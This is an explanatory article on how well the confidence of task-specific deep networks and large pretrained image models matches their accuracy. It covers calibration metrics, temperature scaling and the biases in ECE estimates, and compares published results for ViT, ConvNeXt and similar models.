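# Calibration of large pretrained foundation models compared with task-specific deep networks

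## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A model is calibrated when its confidence in its predictions matches the share of those predictions that are correct. A weather service, for example, is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, if a neural network classifies 100 images with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of the classifications should be right. Calibration matters when people act on a model's confidence. A hospital may let software handle the scans it classifies with high confidence and send the rest to a physician, but this arrangement fails if the software is often confident and wrong.

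Deep networks trained for a single task tend to be overconfident, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Much of machine learning has since moved to foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then used directly or adapted for many tasks. Researchers have reached conflicting answers about whether these models are also overconfident, partly because the models differ and partly because methods for measuring calibration are less settled than they appear when results are reported as a single number.

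### From logits to confidence

For every input, a classifier computes one raw score per class. Researchers call these scores logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and add up to 1, but whether predictions with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time depends on how training shaped the logits.

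Guo and colleagues write the requirement as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. This is top-label calibration, because it concerns only the model's first choice. A stricter definition requires the probabilities of all the other classes to match their frequencies as well. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give a case where the difference matters: a diagnosis system gives 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The patient has good reason to want the 10% to be accurate too. Most studies nonetheless measure the top label only.

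### Expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously, so a test set seldom contains enough predictions at any single confidence value to check the condition above directly. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence instead, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence (confidence above accuracy), and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may reflect only a few predictions.

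The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. ECE is still the usual measure in scientific publications, according to the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

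The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the error. The signed calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy, keeps it. The gap is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Suppose two models each make 1,000 predictions, which fall into two bins of 500.

| | Upper bin: confidence / accuracy | Lower bin: confidence / accuracy | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Signed gap |
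|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.80 | 72.5% | 0.075 | +0.075 |
| Model B | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.65 | 72.5% | 0.075 | −0.075 |

Both models' confidence differs from their accuracy by 0.10 in the upper bin and 0.05 in the lower, so both have an ECE of 0.075, but their errors are in opposite directions. In the upper bin, model A's confidence implies 25 errors in 500 predictions and model B's implies 125, while each model makes 75, so A is overconfident there and B is underconfident. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only ECE.

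The signed gap also has a weakness, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model with confidences of 0.95 and 0.50 and the same two accuracies has a signed gap of zero but an ECE of 0.10, so both numbers are needed to describe a model's calibration.

### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

ECE also doesn't measure whether predictions are useful. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the two apart. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier uncertainty, makes the more general point that an uninformative model can trivially minimise ECE.

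For this reason many studies add two scores that reward informative predictions as well as calibrated ones. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Some authors sum the squares over all classes, and some take the square root. Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL, and both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The model that answers 0.5 for every cat and dog has an NLL of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25, while a model that was always certain and right would score zero on both.

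If the event to forecast is "the prediction is correct" and all predictions in a bin share the same confidence, models A and B both have a Brier score of 0.190. As Kumar and colleagues explain, this is the sum of the squared calibration error (0.006 here) and a term for sharpness (0.184), which recalibrating the two bins would not change. NLL is 0.586 for model A and 0.565 for model B, and would be 0.548 for either if it were calibrated. Model A does worse because it is overconfident, and the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. Neither score distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, and a gain in accuracy can lower both while calibration stays the same. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers and found both scores so closely correlated with classification error that they also plotted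 each score after removing the part that accuracy predicts.

### Temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax.

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top confidence is 0.67 at $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged. At $T = 0.5$ the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.87. At $T = 2$ they become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.51. An overconfident model therefore needs $T$ above 1, and an underconfident model needs $T$ below 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so the predicted class and accuracy stay the same.

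One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on a calibration set, meaning labelled examples held out from training. The search takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is the only unknown. Lowering $T$ sharpens the probabilities, which reduces the average NLL only if the model's first choices are right often enough. For the same three logits, moving from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.5$ lowers the NLL from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is the true one, but raises it from 2.41 to 4.14 if the third class is.

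If models A and B were two-class classifiers, the best $T$ would be about 1.68 for A and 0.62 for B, and their ECE would fall from 0.075 to about 0.005 for A and 0.012 for B. The fitted temperature therefore also indicates whether a model is overconfident ($T > 1$) or underconfident ($T < 1$), and Minderer and colleagues use it this way. A single $T$ either lowers or raises the confidence of every prediction, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. More flexible post-hoc methods can, but they require fitting more parameters.

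Temperature scaling also assumes that the calibration set resembles the data the model will later run on. Researchers call test data in-distribution when it resembles the training data, and call a difference between the two distribution shift. For example, if a classifier is trained on clear photographs and then run on blurred ones, a temperature fitted on the clear photographs may not calibrate its confidence on the blurred ones.

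### Why ECE estimates vary

The ECE of a model on a test set depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as the number of bins. Averaging within a bin lets overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel, so with unlimited data a binned estimate can understate the true error but not overstate it. Kumar and colleagues proved this and then measured the effect with VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. (ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose standard benchmark has 1,000 object classes and about 1.3 million training images.) After recalibration, the network's calibration error was about 0.02 when estimated with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

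Small samples instead bias the ECE estimate upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions in a bin, all with confidence 0.9, the bin's accuracy will differ from 0.9 by about 0.024 on average, by chance alone. Because ECE uses absolute values, errors in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. At confidence 0.6 the average difference is about 0.039, since outcomes vary more when the probability is closer to 0.5. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, which increases the upward bias.

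This bias therefore depends on accuracy, which is awkward for anyone comparing a strong model with a weak one. Minderer and colleagues derive its size for the squared gap in a bin of $n_i$ predictions:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(C) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, C)\bigr)$$

$R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. The variance of $R$ is greatest when accuracy is one half and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. The covariance of $R$ and $C$ is larger when more confident answers are more often right. Both effects favour accurate models. In a set of related image classifiers that differed in size and pretraining, Minderer and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between ECE and classification error after temperature scaling. Whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of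 bins. They recommend judging ECE and accuracy together, because the set of models that no other model beats on both measures rarely changes with the choice of bins.

Bins can have equal width, each covering the same range of confidence, or equal mass, each holding the same number of predictions. Networks give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, so with equal widths one or two crowded bins determine the result and the rest are nearly empty. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found that the ranking of recalibration methods stayed more stable under equal-mass bins when they varied the number of bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated predictions with a known calibration error and confidences distributed like those of real image classifiers. Equal-mass bins gave less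 biased estimates of that error throughout. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which recalibration methods aim to produce.

The simulations also show roughly how much data a claim about calibration needs. Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 predictions to reliably detect a miscalibration of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Better estimators reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can estimate the squared version of ECE consistently without assumptions about the data.

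Published studies use different bins to compute ECE. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-mass bins. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) used 15 equal-mass bins and checked its main results with 25 and 50. An ECE of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in each paper, and comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. NLL and the Brier score need no bins, which is another reason to report them. The signed gap also needs no bins. For models A and B, its standard error on 1,000 predictions is about 0.014, so a gap of 0.075 leaves little doubt about the direction.

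### Task-specific networks and four uses of a pretrained model

A task-specific network is a deep network trained mainly or only on data for the task it performs, such as a classifier that learns ImageNet's 1,000 classes from ImageNet's training images. The definition includes "mainly" because pretraining on another task's data is an old practice. For example, the networks that Guo and colleagues tested on bird species and car models were first trained on ImageNet.

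Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, for example by fine-tuning. Their examples include GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to recognise which text belongs to which image.

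The source of a foundation model's confidence depends on how people use the model. In fine-tuning, training continues on labelled examples of the target task, usually with a new output layer, and the whole network can adjust to those labels. A linear probe leaves the pretrained encoder frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, so the task's labels affect only that classifier.

Zero-shot use involves no training on examples of the task. To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user feeds the names of the candidate classes to its text encoder and the photograph to its image encoder. The similarity between the image and each name, multiplied by a scale factor learned in pretraining, is the logit for that class. This procedure never fits the confidence to the task's labels, and the user's choice of class names affects the confidence.

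In generative use, a language model produces text by assigning a probability, at each step, to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the answer's letter can serve as the confidence. A free-text answer has no single top-class probability, so researchers have to construct a confidence, for instance by asking the model to write a percentage. The version of the model they test also matters, because training after pretraining can change the token probabilities. A base model has gone through pretraining only, while a post-trained model has also had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

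Authors use the term "foundation model" loosely. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls the concept vague because it is hard to specify how broad the training data must be. In Hekler and colleagues' study, one version of the abstract describes ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three families of image classifiers, as foundation models, and another version calls them "current-generation models". The study's BEiT classifier builds on the same base-size transformer as ViT-B/16, which Minderer and colleagues list at 86.9 million parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, about two thousand times as many. Pretraining does not distinguish the study's foundation models from its traditional ones either, since ViT-B/16 counts as traditional although it was also pretrained, on the large version of ImageNet with some 21,000 classes, before fine-tuning on the standard version.

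## How are task-specific deep networks miscalibrated?

The task-specific networks of the 2010s were mostly overconfident, and the accurate ones were often worse calibrated than the smaller networks they replaced. This surprised Guo and colleagues, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had reported in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues tested newer networks on six image datasets, including house numbers and ImageNet, and on four datasets of news articles and film reviews.

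Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 45,000 used for training. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, classified 55% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, classified 72% correctly and had an ECE of 0.165. If the ResNet was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.89.

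| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before / after temperature scaling | NLL before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 0.049 / 0.020 | 1.66 / 1.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 0.165 / 0.013 | 1.50 / 1.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 24.9% | 0.127 / 0.010 | 1.12 / 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 28.0% | 0.150 / 0.023 | 1.34 / 1.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 26.5% | 0.104 / 0.012 | 1.01 / 0.90 |
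| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.6% | 0.063 / 0.020 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 0.055 / 0.019 | 0.90 / 0.87 |

The number after each network's name is its layer count, and stochastic depth means randomly skipping layers during training. Overconfidence raises NLL. ResNet-110 makes 38% fewer errors than LeNet, but its NLL is only 10% lower. After temperature scaling, its NLL is 37% lower.

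ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10 across the 19 pairs of network and dataset. It was below 0.01 for the house numbers and for one set of news articles, where the networks' error rates were only 2% and 3%. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a network that is overconfident at every confidence level cannot have an ECE above its error rate. As a share of the error rate, ECE on these two datasets was about as large as on ImageNet.

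### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. They deepened a ResNet while keeping 64 filters per layer, and widened another while keeping 14 layers. ECE on CIFAR-100 grew substantially with both depth and width, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, raised the ECE of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy.

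Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, had the opposite effect. The ECE of ResNet-110 kept falling as the penalty grew, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Yet the top ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones.

Guo et al. did not claim that these choices cause miscalibration. The link between size and overconfidence is also specific to networks of that period, since Minderer et al. and Hekler et al. found later image models in which it does not hold.

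### How training produces overconfidence

Networks usually learn by lowering their NLL on the training examples. A network classifies an example correctly once the true class has the largest logit, but the NLL reaches zero only if that class's probability reaches 1, which would take infinitely large logits. So even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the NLL by enlarging the weights and therefore the logits. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. It helps on examples the network gets right and hurts on those it gets wrong, almost all of which are by this stage outside the training set.

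Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly but only 80% of test examples. For simplicity, let the larger logit exceed the smaller by the same margin $m$ on every example. Its confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

| Margin $m$ | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL | Signed gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.513 | −0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0 |
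| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.527 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.818 | +0.18 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 1.600 | +0.20 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row of the table. Training NLL falls from each row to the next, so training continues down the table. Test NLL is lowest in the row where confidence equals accuracy and rises in the rows below it.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens in logistic regression, a linear classifier, when a linear boundary can separate the training classes. Under gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, the size of the weights grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the boundary they define approaches the one with the widest margin. If that widest-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually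 grows logarithmically too. The number of errors can still fall as the boundary improves, so validation loss can rise while validation error falls.

The proof applies to deep networks only in special cases, but Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm of the weights doubled and training error fell from 4% to zero. Validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

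Guo and colleagues found that test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) diverged when they trained a ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100. Both measures dropped when the researchers cut the learning rate (the step size of training) at epoch 250. NLL then climbed for the rest of training while test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network overfitted in its probabilities but not in its classifications. The best temperature also rose during training, as one would expect if the logits were growing.

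In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked its correct and incorrect test predictions separately. Test NLL and ECE both began to rise after epoch 150. The whole increase in NLL came from misclassified images, while NLL on correctly classified images kept falling, so the network was becoming more confident in both its wrong and its correct predictions.

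Mukhoti and colleagues tried early stopping by choosing the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, which improved test ECE but gave much higher test error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains this conflict by splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error, the part that recalibration cannot remove. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither. Berta and colleagues therefore choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and correct the calibration error afterwards.

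### What temperature scaling achieved on these networks

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the seven CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks to between 0.010 and 0.023. No other post-hoc method that Guo and colleagues tried beat it by more than 0.001 on any of the seven. A single parameter may have been enough because training had made all the logits too large by a similar factor, in which case dividing by that factor would correct most of the miscalibration. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal.

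More flexible methods could worsen calibration or accuracy. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and Guo and colleagues fit them on only 5,000 images. Matrix scaling raised the ECE of ResNet-110 from 0.165 to 0.255. Histogram binning, which replaces the probabilities in each bin with observed frequencies, lowered ECE to 0.027 but increased the test error from 27.8% to 34.8%.

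On the document datasets, temperature scaling did about as well as the alternatives. All these results are for in-distribution test data, and overconfidence can grow under distribution shift.

### The calibration generalization gap

The growth of logits explains how a network becomes overconfident, but not which networks will. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, approach this question by measuring ECE on the training set as well as on the test set:

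$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

The inequality is always true. Its use is to separate how well a network is calibrated on the examples it has learned from, which is $\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}$, from how much worse it is on new ones, which is the calibration generalization gap. Carrell and colleagues make two empirical claims about these terms. In most settings, they argue, $\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}$ is close to zero, and the calibration gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap:

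$$\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathrm{Error}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{Error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

If both claims hold, a network that makes about as many errors on new data as on its training data must be well calibrated.

They used CIFAR-5m, which contains millions of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They trained two copies of a small Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to tell cars from trucks. One copy trained on 10,000 images 100 times each, and the other trained on a million different images once each. Both processed a million images in total, so only the repetition differed.

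Early in training, the copy trained on repeated images was well calibrated but not yet accurate, with a test ECE below 0.05 and a test error above 20%. By batch 992, most of its predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more, and its test ECE was rising while its test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, its training error and training ECE were near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error, as in the last row of the margin table. The copy trained on new images throughout had a test ECE of at most 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

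Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Their final test ECE rose roughly in line with test error. The bound on the calibration gap held throughout training for several other architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets and AlexNet, and also held with ten classes.

The bound is less informative than it looks for a network with no training errors, because the generalization gap then equals the test error, which ECE cannot exceed if the network is overconfident throughout. The comparison between repeated and new images is stronger evidence because it isolates the effect of repetition, though it comes from small networks and synthetic images.

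The claim about training data also has exceptions. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Its training ECE started low, rose in the middle of training and then fell. But their results support the other half of the argument, because with the Muon optimiser, training ECE dropped almost to zero while test ECE stayed high.

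### What this predicts for a model that rarely sees an example twice

A model that sees each training example only once cannot lower its loss by memorising the answers. If its confidence exceeds its accuracy on these new examples, its training loss goes up. Training and test performance stay close, and Carrell and colleagues' argument then implies a small test ECE, however large the model is.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It proves that a two-class prediction model is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs would much reduce its expected loss on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. For models trained on massive datasets, the two losses are nearly equal, so lowering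 one also lowers the other.

Miscalibration may also depend on when developers stop training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes the difference in calibration between language models and image classifiers to this choice. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about test error and often continue past that point. Soudry and colleagues had recommended judging by validation error instead of validation loss.

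Some other evidence is consistent with the prediction. Guo and colleagues' ImageNet networks were trained on about 29 times as many images as their CIFAR-100 networks. The ImageNet networks had an ECE of about 0.06, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for the four CIFAR-100 networks other than LeNet, although the architectures and images also differed. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that repeated training on the same data increased calibration error in language models they trained for scientific discovery.

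Plentiful data doesn't guarantee calibration, however. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and the examples far outnumber the parameters. The prediction also applies only to the task and data used in the original training. Fine-tuning usually involves several epochs on a much smaller dataset, and Berta and colleagues warn that this brings back the risk of overfitting even when the pretrained model was well calibrated.

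## Are large pretrained image models overconfident after fine-tuning?

After fine-tuning on ImageNet, some large pretrained image models are slightly overconfident and others are underconfident, with an ECE usually between 0.01 and 0.09. The ImageNet networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.06. The newer models' ECE is not always lower, but they are often underconfident instead. Published estimates for individual models also differ. For ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million parameters, they range from 0.025 to 0.094.

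### Vision Transformers, MLP-Mixer and BiT

Guo and colleagues found that larger and more accurate networks were often more overconfident. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues at Google tested whether this was still true of newer image classifiers. They published measurements for 180 models from 16 families, and analysed 28 models from eight of those families in the paper. They used one family, CLIP, zero-shot. The other seven were trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000-class training set, most of them after pretraining.

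| Family | Type of network | Pretraining | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer on image patches | Large labelled datasets | 87–633 |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers only | 300 million labelled images or more | 60–590 |
| BiT | ResNet | Up to 300 million labelled images | 26–937 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media images, with hashtags as labels | 88–829 |
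| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels | 26–384 |
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | Convolutional | Self-training, with another network's predictions as labels | 8–67 |
| AlexNet (2012) | Convolutional | None | 62 |

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images. Minderer and colleagues computed ECE on 40,000 of them and kept the other 10,000 for fitting temperatures.

ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated compared with AlexNet and with Guo and colleagues' networks. Minderer and colleagues report ECEs of 0.010 and 0.017 for two ViT models with accuracies of 80.6% and 88.2%, but do not specify whether they measured these before or after temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues' ResNet-152 had an accuracy of 77.7% and an ECE of 0.055 before scaling and 0.019 after. Most of the 28 models were slightly overconfident. The exception, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident.

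ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error before temperature scaling but separated after it, with ViT better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy. SimCLR, pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, pretrained on noisy labels, were worse calibrated for their accuracy than ResNets trained on proper labels. Temperature scaling corrects a model's average over- or underconfidence, so differences in average confidence cannot fully explain why the newest model families were better calibrated.

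In most families, the larger models had a somewhat higher ECE after scaling, as Guo and colleagues had also found, but made fewer classification errors. Changing the size of a BiT model therefore traded accuracy against calibration but never brought the model level with ViT.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate, but ECE after temperature scaling went from 0.0185 to 0.0182 to 0.0185 for the smallest BiT, and from 0.027 to 0.031 to 0.024 for a larger one. We can't tell from these figures whether more data makes a model more or less confident on average, because temperature scaling removes that difference.

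### Underconfidence in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA

The convolutional networks in that comparison were mostly based on ResNet, a mid-2010s design. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is also convolutional but borrows design and training choices from transformers. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared it with DeiT3, which uses the ViT architecture with an improved training recipe. The base versions of both models have nearly 90 million parameters. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the large version of ImageNet, and reach 85.5% accuracy after fine-tuning on the standard version. Equal accuracy makes the comparison cleaner because the bias of an ECE estimate depends on accuracy.

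ConvNeXt was better calibrated at every size that both families offer:

| Size | ConvNeXt: parameters (millions) / ECE | DeiT3: parameters (millions) / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 / 0.022 | 22 / 0.034 |
| Base | 89 / 0.025 | 87 / 0.043 |
| Large | 198 / 0.029 | 304 / 0.047 |
| Largest | 350 / 0.031 | 632 / 0.041 |

Vishniakov and colleagues describe these models as slightly underconfident. Their evidence comes mainly from ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, so their case is weaker for ordinary photographs.

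A year later, Hekler and colleagues found much stronger underconfidence. They compared three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones, using one checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) for each. All six checkpoints came from timm, a public library of image models.

| Checkpoint | Group | Pretraining before the standard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | None |
| Swin-S3-B | Older | None |
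| ViT-B/16 | Older | ImageNet-21k |
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer | ImageNet-21k |
| BEiT-B/16 | Newer | ImageNet-21k, first by filling in hidden parts of images, then with labels |
| EVA-S/14 | Newer | ImageNet-21k, by filling in hidden parts of images |

Hekler and colleagues call the same collection "ImageNet-22k" when describing the newer models. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image and shifts the windows from layer to layer.

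The models were tested on 45,000 validation images, with the remaining tenth of the validation set reserved for recalibration. The newer models were more accurate but had clearly higher ECEs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Reliability diagrams showed that the newer models were underconfident, while the older ones were overconfident.

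If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its mean confidence, so its mean confidence was about 0.77. A user who took its confidences literally would expect 232 errors in 1,000 images, but the model makes 138.

Hekler and colleagues conclude that recent progress in accuracy has worsened calibration, which contradicts Minderer and colleagues. In one version of their abstract, they attribute the underconfidence to "foundation models", although the older group also includes a pretrained model, ViT.

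### Why results for the same model family differ

Two other studies measured some of the same model families. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, tested 13 models from four families, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, tested 13 ImageNet classifiers and recorded whether each was overconfident or underconfident, as well as the size of the error. The table below lists uncalibrated results, with a dash where the paper doesn't report the direction of the error.

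| Model | Study | Accuracy | ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Pinto and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.029 | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.025 | Slightly underconfident |
| ConvNeXt-B | Hekler and colleagues | 86.2% | 0.094 | Underconfident |
| ConvNeXt | Ao and colleagues | 83.5% | 0.036 | Slightly underconfident |
| ViT-B/16 | Pinto and colleagues | 78.0% | 0.014 | – |
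| ViT-B/16 | Hekler and colleagues | 81.8% | 0.038 | Overconfident |
| ViT | Ao and colleagues | 83.3% | 0.022 | Slightly overconfident |
| DeiT3-B | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.043 | Slightly underconfident |
| Swin-B | Pinto and colleagues | 84.7% | 0.084 | – |
| Swin | Ao and colleagues | 84.4% | 0.087 | Underconfident |
| BEiT | Ao and colleagues | 85.9% | 0.057 | Underconfident |

Hekler and colleagues report an ECE for ConvNeXt-B that is more than three times as high as either of the other two values, although all three models have the same name and nominally the same pretraining and fine-tuning data.

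Differences in binning can't explain this. The difference between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy is never larger than its ECE, whichever bins are used. An ECE of 0.025 therefore means Vishniakov and colleagues' ConvNeXt had a mean confidence within 2.5 percentage points of its accuracy. If Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence was 9.4 points below its accuracy. The two models must have given different confidences to much the same images.

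The accuracies differ too, by 0.7 points. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 45,000 images is about 0.16 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two teams probably used different weights or prepared the images differently.

Image preprocessing alone can have a large effect. When Pinto and colleagues changed it, the accuracy of their smallest BiT model rose from 74.0% to 80.1%, and its ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.016. For a larger BiT, ECE fell from 0.076 to 0.038. Hekler and colleagues have published their code and model outputs, so others could trace the discrepancy for ConvNeXt.

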